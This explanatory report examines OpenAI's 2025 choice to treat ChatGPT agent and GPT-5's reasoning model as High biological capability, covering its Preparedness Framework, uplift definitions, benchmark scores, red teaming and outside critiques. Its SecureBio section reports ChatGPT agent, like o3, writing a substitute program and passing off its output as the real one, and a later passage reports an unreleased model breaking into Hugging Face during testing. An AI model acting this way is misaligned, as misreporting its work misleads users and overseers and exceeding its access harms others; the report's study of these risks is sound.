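# OpenAI's first High biological capability designations: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

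## What did OpenAI decide in July and August 2025?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released two AI systems, ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, under precautions designed for models that could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called High, which a model reaches in biology when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that either ChatGPT agent or GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, had reached this level, but it applied the High safeguards to both as a precaution.

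In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which sets out the product's safety tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to treat the launch as High. A model treated as High gets the safeguards that the level requires, without a finding that it crossed the threshold. ChatGPT agent was the first release treated this way, as OpenAI confirmed three weeks later in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Press reports tended to simplify the decision. Fortune (2025) described ChatGPT agent as the first product that OpenAI had classified as having a "high" capability for biorisk, and took that to mean that the model can give novices meaningful assistance, which was more than OpenAI had claimed.

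### The two products

ChatGPT agent was a mode of ChatGPT in which the model carried out tasks on its own computer instead of only answering questions. A user could ask it to plan a trip and make the bookings, or to turn a set of documents into a spreadsheet. OpenAI built it by merging two earlier products: deep research, which runs long chains of web searches and writes up the results, and Operator, which clicks, scrolls and types on websites through a remote browser. The company added a terminal (a text window for running code) with limited network access, and connectors, which let the model read from a user's other services, such as Gmail or Google Drive. The model belongs to the same family as o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Reasoning models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

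A model that can search, read and run code can assist with more of a biology project than one that answers from memory. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that the model scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, the company's own test of finding obscure information on the web, 17.4 percentage points above deep research. Pro, Plus and Team subscribers got access first, with 400 messages a month for Pro users and 40 for the others, but users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. Business and university customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans got access on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

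GPT-5 is a set of models. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answers the harder ones. A router quickly chooses between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and any explicit request from the user to think hard. OpenAI presented gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

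GPT-5 reached far more people than ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) announced the system for all ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan. OpenAI also offered gpt-5-thinking to outside developers through its API, which lets them build the model into their own software. OpenAI noted that this was its first API release of a model it was treating as High in biology. The company may not know who a developer's customers are, so it had a new kind of user to monitor.

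### The policy behind the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running into hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary misuse, such as fraud or harassment, falls under other policies. The framework's three "tracked categories" of capability are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. To be tracked, a capability must create a plausible and measurable risk of severe harm. The harm must also be one that existing tools could not cause in the same way without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or infeasible to undo.

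Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and security controls against theft of the model. For a model that reaches Critical, safeguards must be in place during development. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would suffice at that level, so under the framework it was to halt further development until it had.

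OpenAI's staff put a new model through a set of automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders from different departments. SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as work with outside experts or laboratory trials. Under the framework, SAG bases its finding on all the available evidence, not on the test scores alone.

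Where safeguards are needed, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the risk that remains. SAG then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

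SAG therefore advises but has no veto. Leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it, and the framework states that SAG cannot "filibuster". Outside experts may contribute evidence, but only OpenAI's internal bodies have a formal say in the decision.

The framework does not list "treated as High" among the findings SAG can make. Under the nearest provision, OpenAI is to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before anyone has made a formal determination. In July and August OpenAI went further and put the full set of safeguards into operation without settling whether the models had reached the High threshold.

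### From April to August 2025

- 15 April: OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which governed both decisions. The revision dropped the old Low and Medium ratings and kept High and Critical.
- Later in April: OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models to go through the new process. SAG determined that neither reached High in any tracked category, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*.
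- May: Anthropic, a rival developer, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against weapons-related misuse, although it wrote in Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model required them.
- 18 June: OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology.
- 17 July: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry.
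- 7 August: OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated gpt-5-thinking in the same way.

The June warning came 29 days before the first release it applied to. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI argued that the abilities that help scientists design vaccines and find drugs could also help people with little expertise recreate biological threats. It considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It also restated the framework's promise more concretely. It would hold back a High model until it was confident that it had dealt with the risks, which might mean delaying the release, limiting who could use the model or removing some features. The company gave no date. In an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said only that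 some of o3's successors would reach the High level.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that its tests rest on hard-to-test assumptions about the path to a biological weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse in the real world. These limits help explain why the July decision did not quite match the June forecast. The company had predicted that future models would reach High, and a month later it released one without being able to establish that it had reached High or confidently rule that out.

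### What was new

Until that summer, OpenAI had justified releasing its models by pointing to their limited capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the April framework that its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. It used the same reasoning for o3 and for earlier models. Under the first version of the framework, SAG recommended a Medium rating for o3-mini on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the company could then release only models that scored Medium or below after protective measures were in place.

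In principle, the older rule already allowed safeguards to lower a dangerous model's score from High to Medium. Under Version 2, OpenAI would judge such cases by separately assessing each safeguard and how well it works. This replaced rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which the company had come to consider a flawed method.

ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI released on the basis of its safeguards rather than a claim that it was too weak to pose a serious risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, and it reached the same finding for gpt-5-thinking in August. OpenAI's argument is that even if these models can give a novice meaningful help, the safeguards are enough to prevent severe harm.

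OpenAI had already put early versions of some of these safeguards, the biology filters and monitoring, on o3 and other models, and it used that period to improve them. By OpenAI's reasoning, ChatGPT agent, unlike o3, might not have met the company's standard for release without them.

Safeguards are a less secure basis for a release than the absence of a dangerous ability, because they have to keep working for as long as the product is in use, against people trying to defeat them. A model that lacks the ability stays harmless in that respect even if every filter fails. OpenAI acknowledged that someone might discover a serious way around its protections after launch. Outsiders also have less information than SAG had for judging those protections, because the system cards only summarize the internal Safeguards Report and omit details that could help an attacker.

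### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

The new argument requires evidence about both what the model could do for someone with bad intentions and whether such a person could get it to do so.

The ordinary ChatGPT declines many dangerous requests, so a low score on tests of the first kind might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. OpenAI therefore trains and tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse. It never releases this version to the public, and it lists preventing the version's theft among the aims of its security controls. Even these results are only a lower bound on the model's ability, since better prompting, further training or better tools might draw out more.

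For the second kind, testers attack the finished product. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to withhold. OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a range of forbidden questions. The company expects that anyone using a model to build a biological weapon would have to question it persistently over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only one question would not help them much.

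Red teaming is the search for such weaknesses by people who deliberately try to make the system fail, so that its developer can fix them before others find them. This is difficult in biology because, as OpenAI explained in June, most skilled red teamers cannot judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice in breaking AI models. The company recruited both and paired them for its most sophisticated tests.

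Biological research is often dual-use, meaning the same knowledge can serve legitimate science or harm. Advice on why a virology experiment failed may be as useful to an attacker as to a vaccine researcher, and the wording of the question seldom shows which of them is asking. Refusing outright suits an openly malicious request, but OpenAI argued that it suits dual-use questions badly, because a model can often answer them safely in general terms, even though a sufficiently detailed answer could help someone do harm. For the general public, OpenAI chose to err on the side of caution. Its models were to explain the science but leave out step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems, even for users who had good reasons to ask.

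## What must a model be able to do to count as High in biology?

To count as High in biology, a model must give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines this assistance relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Which models qualify depends on how one reads these terms, and OpenAI explains only some of them.

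### The terms of the definition

"Counterfactual" help is help the person would otherwise have lacked. If a model gives a novice a procedure they could have found with a search engine in 2021, that help does not count, even if the text looks alarming. OpenAI does not list the 2021 tools, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they are presumably search engines, scientific databases and textbooks, with unlimited time to use them.

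Because the year is fixed, OpenAI does not subtract the help that earlier chatbots already gave. A new model could therefore be High even if it were no more useful than its predecessor or a competitor's model. Competitors' models matter later, when SAG judges the safeguards. If OpenAI rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a High or Critical system without comparable protections, it could relax its own requirements. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and conclude that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

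A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". That seems to exclude a complete layperson and include a biology undergraduate, but it sets no clear upper limit. In June, Fortune (2025) described the concern more loosely, as being about people with "little to no scientific expertise". A model would need to be considerably more capable to guide such a person through laboratory work, so Fortune's description makes the threshold sound harder to reach than it is.

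The definition requires that a model enable a novice to create the threat, so speeding up one step is not enough unless the novice can then create it. But OpenAI does not specify what the novice already has. A missing piece of advice may be enough for someone who has a laboratory and materials, but someone without them needs far more. In its June post, OpenAI described physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one.

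"Known" means that the model need not help invent anything. OpenAI associates this level with a higher likelihood and frequency of terrorism by non-state actors (people not acting for a government) using familiar kinds of threats. OpenAI does not define "meaningful", the word that sets how much help is enough.

### How Critical differs, and where chemistry fits

A model can reach Critical in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's category for agents that spread easily and kill many of those infected. Or, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Guiding a novice through making a known pathogen meets neither condition, so a model that can do only that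 is High. OpenAI warns that if the ability to create highly dangerous novel threats spread, it could cause millions of deaths, and society would have few defenses.

Neither definition covers help with known threats that is usable only by experts. Outside experts raised this concern while OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI built safeguards against such help too. OpenAI still called help to novices the "threshold of record" for High.

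Although the definition covers chemical threats, OpenAI relies mainly on biological tests to decide whether a model has reached either level because, it says, biological threats could be more severe. Unlike a chemical, an infectious agent can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. This is a good reason to test biology first, but it does not show that a model's skill in biology predicts its skill in chemistry. The tests might miss a model that is strong in chemistry but weak in virology. A model strong in biology but weak in chemistry is less of a concern, because OpenAI promises safeguards against both kinds of threat once the biological evidence points to High.

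### OpenAI's shorter versions

OpenAI has described the High threshold in several ways, and the differences are larger than they look.

| Where | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to 2021 tools | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI's biology post, June 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training | Not stated | Creating biological or chemical threats |
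| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card, July 2025, summary | A novice | Not stated | Creating severe biological harm |
| The same card, threat model | Novices | Not stated | Acquiring, or creating and deploying, known biological threats |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 card, August 2025 | A novice | Not stated | Creating severe biological harm |

The June change from "background" to "training" is small and probably unintended. Leaving out the 2021 baseline matters more, because without a baseline readers cannot tell whether help that was already easy to find should count.

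The system cards also change the outcome, from creating a threat to causing severe harm. A novice who grows a dangerous pathogen has created a threat but has not yet harmed anyone. To cause severe harm, the novice must also release it successfully, and on a very large scale if "severe" has the framework's meaning. Read literally, the system cards set a higher bar than the framework does.

The cards' wording is probably shorthand, because OpenAI presented both decisions as applications of the framework. But it limits what readers can conclude from the company's disclaimer. A model that helps novices make a known pathogen, but not release it effectively, would already be High under the framework, yet there could still be no definitive evidence that it helps them "create severe biological harm".

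### Measuring uplift

The framework contains no formula, but its comparison translates naturally into one. For a given group of novices and a given task,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with 2021 tools)

where P is the probability that a member of the group completes the task. One could also divide the first probability by the second and ask how many times likelier success has become. The framework does not indicate which of the two OpenAI has in mind.

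The choice can change the verdict. The table below uses invented figures to show the chance of completing a difficult laboratory task for two groups who might both count as novices, and for a mixed population of 100 people from the first group and 900 from the second.

| Invented example | 2021 tools | 2024 tools, with chatbots | New model | Gain over 2021 | Gain over 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
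| Graduates with some laboratory practice | 10% | 16% | 20% | 10 points, or 2 times | 4 points, or 1.25 times |
| People with one biology course | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.9 points, or 10 times | 0.5 points, or 2 times |
| Mixed population of 1,000 | 1.09% | 2.05% | 2.9% | 1.81 points, or 2.7 times | 0.85 points, or 1.4 times |

If "meaningful" means a gain of at least five percentage points, the model is High only if OpenAI looks at the graduates and uses 2021 as the comparison year. If it means at least tripling the chance of success, the model is High only if OpenAI looks at the people with one course, again compared with 2021. In the mixed population, the model fails both tests in both years.

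The difference in success rates is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the expected number of extra successes. The ratio helps reveal when a nearly impossible task has become merely unlikely, which matters because even a few extra successes with a weapon that could kill thousands would be a disaster. But the ratio is hard to measure when success is rare. If the true success rate with 2021 tools were 0.1%, there would be no successes in about nine out of ten studies of 100 people using those tools, and the ratio couldn't be calculated because it would require dividing by zero.

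The baseline year affects how soon a model counts as High. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI set the High threshold for speeding up AI research at help equivalent to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career assistant, relative to 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that with a 2021 baseline, models would already have been very close to that threshold in April 2025. OpenAI chose 2021, the more cautious baseline, for biology.

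### How many novices?

The definition also does not state what share of novices the model must enable. On a loose reading, 0.01% would be enough, while a strict reading would require 100%. If a million people had the relevant background, a model would meet the loose standard by enabling 100 of them to create a biological threat, but would have to enable all million to meet the strict one. A company that adopted the strict reading could therefore release a very dangerous model without finding that it was High.

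thezvi was more favorable, judging that the new biological and chemical thresholds were stronger and made more sense than those in the first version of the framework. The two assessments are compatible. The text is fairly clear about the kind of help that counts and silent about the amount.

OpenAI might reasonably argue that a published figure would be falsely precise, because nobody can measure the share of novices who could build a weapon. It offers a three-part procedure instead of a number.

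The first is the set of preset scores on automated tests, which the framework calls "indicative thresholds". The GPT-5 system card gives one example, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves, and for each they wrote three questions about a procedure that had gone wrong. Twelve other PhD-level experts then took the test. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile score in that group.

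If the automated results leave doubt, SAG can ask for deeper studies, which the framework calls "deep dives". For ChatGPT agent, seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. OpenAI asked them to rate how much it would help users at different levels of experience. These ratings addressed uplift more directly than a test score does, but they were opinions about novices, made without observing any. The experts also compared the model with other models and resources they knew, which is a different baseline from the tools of 2021.

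The last part is SAG's "holistic judgment", in which it also considers how sound the tests were. This lets SAG discount a high score on a flawed test, or take seriously a worrying result that no preset score covered. But outsiders cannot check the decision against a rule. The procedure settles who decides and what they look at, but the objection still holds on one point, because it remains unclear whether SAG's members have in mind 0.01% of novices, 10%, or most of them.

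### Why a test score cannot settle the matter

The definition concerns what a person can do with a model's answers, but an automated test measures only the answers. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has a threshold that compares a model with PhD-level scientists, and no novice takes part. To conclude from a high score that a model is High, one has to assume that novices will ask the right questions, recognize good advice and carry it out themselves. A novice might fail at any of these. A low score does not rule out High either, because a model could help with parts of the work that the test does not cover.

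A direct test would randomly assign novices to work with the model or with 2021 tools and count how many in each group succeeded. Running this test on a real weapon would be irresponsible, so researchers have to substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was investing in laboratory studies of this kind. These studies match the definition more closely than any automated test, but researchers still have to judge how well the harmless task represents the dangerous one. The 2021 comparison is also becoming harder to reproduce because search engines now display answers written by AI.

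### Has OpenAI changed the threshold since?

OpenAI has added to the definition but does not appear to have replaced it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how the company complies with Californian and European AI law, repeats the High and Critical wording almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3 of a scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 2021 baseline and the description of a novice are unchanged. The framework adds a lower Tier 1 for models that offer minimal advantage over public information or only minor help to experts. OpenAI also wrote that some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that a model that passes them has not necessarily crossed it.

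The new document gives examples for each tier, which the 2025 framework did not. A Tier 2 model provides "accurate, detailed, and contextually relevant" information, similar to what a person would learn from talking to an expert and hard for a non-specialist to find in manuals or on the open internet. It also enables successful troubleshooting. In July 2025, OpenAI had used the same three adjectives for ChatGPT agent's answers in the expert deep dives, although those experts also found errors that could set a user back months. ChatGPT agent looks closer to High under the 2026 examples than OpenAI's disclaimer suggested. The examples still do not specify what share of novices a model would have to help.

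A larger revision may be coming. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of developments in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in that category, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework, and no rewritten version seems to have appeared by early December.

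OpenAI was still using the two levels for biology in November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical biological capability. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry.

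## What did the capability tests show?

ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking scored close to o3 on most of the biology tests, even though OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in April. All three models beat typical experts on some kinds of laboratory questions and fell short of them on others. The clearest advance was in ChatGPT agent's ability to find and combine information from many sources, which was evident mainly when outside experts used it.

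OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent four written tests. Three weeks later it gave gpt-5-thinking the same four, one scored more strictly, and added a fifth. SecureBio, a nonprofit research group that works on catastrophic biological risks, examined both models. OpenAI also arranged two expert exercises for ChatGPT agent.

### The written tests

The broadest test covers five stages of creating a biological threat, which OpenAI calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. The model writes long answers, and an older OpenAI model grades them against a detailed rubric. OpenAI compared the grader's marks with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric where the expert objected.

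OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent and o3, both with web access, scored above 20% at every stage. It concluded that models with web access seem able to gather relevant information on the whole process, and later said much the same about the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking. But OpenAI published no human score for this test, so it is hard to know whether 20% is a lot. The definition of High depends on a comparison with a biology student using a 2021 search engine, who might have scored higher or lower than the models.

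The other tests concern laboratory work. OpenAI later wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it considers learning laboratory skills one of the main obstacles for a novice, especially the skills that people learn from experience and seldom write down.

In the virology test, the model reads about a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and chooses from a list of answers. SecureBio wrote the 350 questions with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. In July the model had to pick a single answer, and human experts averaged 40%. ChatGPT agent's helpful-only version scored no higher than earlier models, but every model beat the experts, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024 without any of the High safeguards. Beating the experts on this test was therefore weak evidence that a model had reached High.

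By August SecureBio had made the test harder, and OpenAI adopted the new version on SecureBio's recommendation. A model now gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Since each question has at least four statements, a random guess succeeds at most about one time in sixteen. OpenAI reported that all the models it tested still beat the experts, who scored 22.1% on this version. The experts' score is lower than in July because the scoring is stricter, so a model's results on the two versions cannot be compared.

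ProtocolQA tests whether a model can repair a faulty procedure. FutureHouse, a research organization, took published laboratory protocols, inserted glaring errors and described the failed result. OpenAI turned 108 of these questions from multiple choice into short written answers, which made them harder. OpenAI also gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 54%. ChatGPT agent scored highest of any model, but still below the median scientist. gpt-5-thinking scored lower than ChatGPT agent.

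The tacit knowledge test, also written with Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some are meant to be answerable only by people who know the field well enough to track down a paper's authors, and others only by people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI compared the models with an expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63%, and with the experts' most common answers, which scored 80%. Every model scored between the two, a range of about ten questions. In August, o3 still had the highest score, and gpt-5-thinking had not improved on it.

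TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from scientists' own protocols, was new in August. Scientists who started from a published protocol had to change at least several steps so that a model could not simply recall the original. They also introduced subtler errors than those in ProtocolQA. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point ahead of o3, which is a difference of one or two answers on the test's 156 questions.

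| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | None published | Above 20% at all five stages | Seemed able to combine information at all five stages |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% with one answer to pick; 22.1% with all true statements to pick | Above 40%, but no higher than earlier models | Above 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | Median 42%; consensus 54% | Highest of the models, but below 42% | Below 42% and below ChatGPT agent |
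| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80th percentile 63%; consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80%, and below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 80th percentile 36.4% | Not in the July tests | Highest of the models, one point above o3 |

### How far to trust the scores

Web access makes these scores harder to interpret. If a model finds the answer to a test question online, it can score well without having the skill the question is meant to measure. OpenAI calls this contamination. In April, it published a ProtocolQA score of 43% for o3 with web access, just above the median scientist. By July, it had removed more of the contamination, and o3's score fell below the median.

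When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on ProtocolQA, it blocked a list of websites and used an automated filter to look for cheating. Staff reviewed every case the filter flagged. These steps make the score a better measure of reasoning, but it may understate how useful the product is. A real user can visit any website, and a model that finds an obscure answer a novice would have missed gives the kind of help that the High threshold covers.

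OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on a model's capability, since a determined user might get more out of the model than its testers did. But OpenAI tested GPT-5 with the model set to give the longest answers it had learned to give, which were longer than API customers could request, so those customers might have gotten slightly weaker results.

The scores also have a wide margin of error. OpenAI estimates it from how much a model's results vary when it answers the same questions repeatedly, and warns that this can understate the margin. The method doesn't account for chance in which questions were chosen for the test. On a 60-question test where a model scores 70%, that alone could add a margin of up to about 12 points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because the models answer the same questions, but gaps of one or two points still mean little.

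### What SecureBio found

Eight SecureBio staff tested the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent through ChatGPT. They entered the questions by hand, so they could test only a sample. Some were control questions that o3 and other leading models always answered correctly. Others were hard questions that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, though at least one human expert had gotten each one right.

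ChatGPT agent did no better than o3 on virology. It answered the ten control questions correctly and failed the 15 hard ones. It scored below o3 on 20 questions from two other SecureBio tests, but the product seemed to have changed by then. It had started to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, whereas before it had searched and run code at length. Its scores on those 20 questions may reflect a fault in the product more than the limits of the model.

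The exception was World-Class Biology, a test of knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, and ChatGPT agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 over ten runs. A model with a 15% chance of getting each question right, which was o3's average, would score four or more about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which may have made o3 look weaker than it was. The result suggests an improvement, but ten questions are too few to measure its size.

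SecureBio also set practical computer tasks. ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a DNA design task. It partly succeeded at a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen, where it avoided a mistake that had often stopped earlier models. On a third task, it could not get a biological design program to work, so it wrote its own substitute and presented the output as the real program's, which a novice might well not notice. OpenAI's o3 had done the same after similar failures.

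Two virologists, with six and ten years' experience of handling highly dangerous human viruses, then spent about ten hours with the agent. It gave more accurate citations and links than earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. It could also handle requests that combined background, experimental design and practical help. SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly as capable as o3 except on tasks that require many sources, where it had some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

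SecureBio tested gpt-5-thinking more systematically, running each test ten times. The table gives the model's average scores on four of these tests. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) explained that the Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods.

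| | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 41.4% | 53.7% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | 37.7% | 42.9% | 48.2% | 46.6% |
| o3 | 42.0% | 58.3% | 49.2% | 44.1% |
| o3, helpful-only | Not given | 46.0% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Human experts, on questions chosen for each person | 22.6% | 30.8% | 32.4% | Not given |

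gpt-5-thinking was slightly behind o3 on three of the tests and slightly ahead on World-Class Biology. Both models were well ahead of the human experts wherever there was a human score.

The helpful-only versions did worse than the ordinary ones on several tests, by 11 points for gpt-5-thinking and 12 for o3 on human pathogens. This is awkward for OpenAI, which relies on helpful-only models to measure capability. The ordinary models rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could raise scores only a little, and the extra training may have made the models less capable. Differences between the versions tested may also have contributed. On tests like these, the ordinary model's score can be a better measure of what the model knows.

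Refusals mattered much more on SecureBio's practical and long-form tasks, where the ordinary gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt. Its helpful-only version again performed close to o3's. The two scored 0.825 and 0.830 out of 1 on a long virology design exercise. gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15 at writing code to automate a laboratory robot, below both o3 and the human baseline at 0.22.

### What experts thought of ChatGPT agent

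The seven experts in OpenAI's deep dives rated ChatGPT agent's success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They found it about as good as a specialist at answering questions and helping with laboratory problems. It was weaker at carrying out tasks with tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches.

The experts thought the model could substantially help some people, particularly graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields who already had laboratory experience and good judgment. It might reduce days of research to minutes for them. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and the judgment to spot the model's mistakes, some of which could set even a semi-experienced person back months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

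OpenAI's definition leaves open whether graduate students count as novices, which affects how close this comes to evidence of High capability. If they do count, the experts found substantial help for at least some novices. If "novices" means people at about an undergraduate level, the experts' findings were more reassuring. Either way, the findings don't establish whether the help was enough for someone to create a biological threat.

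The second exercise tested for the higher threshold, Critical. Experts from Signature Science, which specializes in national security work in the life sciences, wrote scenarios to see whether ChatGPT agent without its safeguards could help design new biological threats. They rated none of its responses as Critical. The model was good at summarizing published research on the subject, but they found that it gave no significant help, beyond existing resources, with designing a new threat that was both feasible and dangerous. The results are little evidence about the High threshold, which concerns known threats.

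OpenAI did not list either exercise among its biology evaluations for GPT-5. For that model, it relied on the written tests and SecureBio.

### If o3 was not High, why might these models be?

If o3's scores showed that it was below High, similar scores should have counted as evidence that the new models were below High too. If the new models might have reached High with similar scores, o3 might have as well.

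For ChatGPT agent, part of the answer is that it was better than o3 at working through many sources, which could plausibly help a novice. That answer doesn't apply to gpt-5-thinking, which SecureBio found broadly similar to o3. The thresholds OpenAI published in 2026 are 31% on the virology test, 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on tacit knowledge, and they don't separate gpt-5-thinking from o3 either. Both models would have passed the virology test, going by SecureBio's scores, and failed the other two. Their scores on TroubleshootingBench were only a point apart.

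Before either release, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies usually fail to explain why strong results on biological tests should indicate safety. After the July release, he pointed out in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that OpenAI had never explained why this did not amount to meaningful help. He agreed with OpenAI that ChatGPT agent might be High, but thought the company had not ruled this out for its earlier models.

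OpenAI described ChatGPT agent as an incremental improvement on models that were already "on the cusp" of High. This makes it easier to understand why OpenAI treated the models differently in April and July, but it also means that the test scores alone cannot explain the difference.

### What tests like these can show

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, published in June, a month before ChatGPT agent came out, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They argued that low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that does badly on questions about laboratory work probably adds little risk, while one that does well may or may not be able to help someone in a real laboratory.

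They considered SecureBio's virology test the most informative of the common public tests because it is difficult and focuses on practical knowledge. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA, because its errors are artificial and an attacker could look up the correct version of the published protocol. The models' low scores on it may mean that they were poor at solving laboratory problems, or only at a somewhat unnatural exercise.

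The written tests don't cover physical skill, which people usually learn by practice. They also don't show whether an attacker could get access to a suitable laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Skeptics see the need for physical skill and a laboratory as the main reasons a chatbot is unlikely to turn an amateur into a bioweapons maker.

Ho and Berg took these objections seriously but did not consider them decisive. Expert virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. In their view, even studies in which people do real laboratory work could mislead. Such studies might exaggerate the risk if the task is too easy or if the researchers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, and might understate it because a real attacker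 could have more motivation and time than a study volunteer.

Outsiders also have to take much of the companies' evidence on trust. Ho and Berg noted that companies have an incentive to test too little, because finding a dangerous capability means extra work and delay. They accepted that some secrecy is necessary but thought companies also left out harmless details that readers need. But *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared three companies' reports, counted OpenAI's report on o3 among the most detailed that developers had published that spring.

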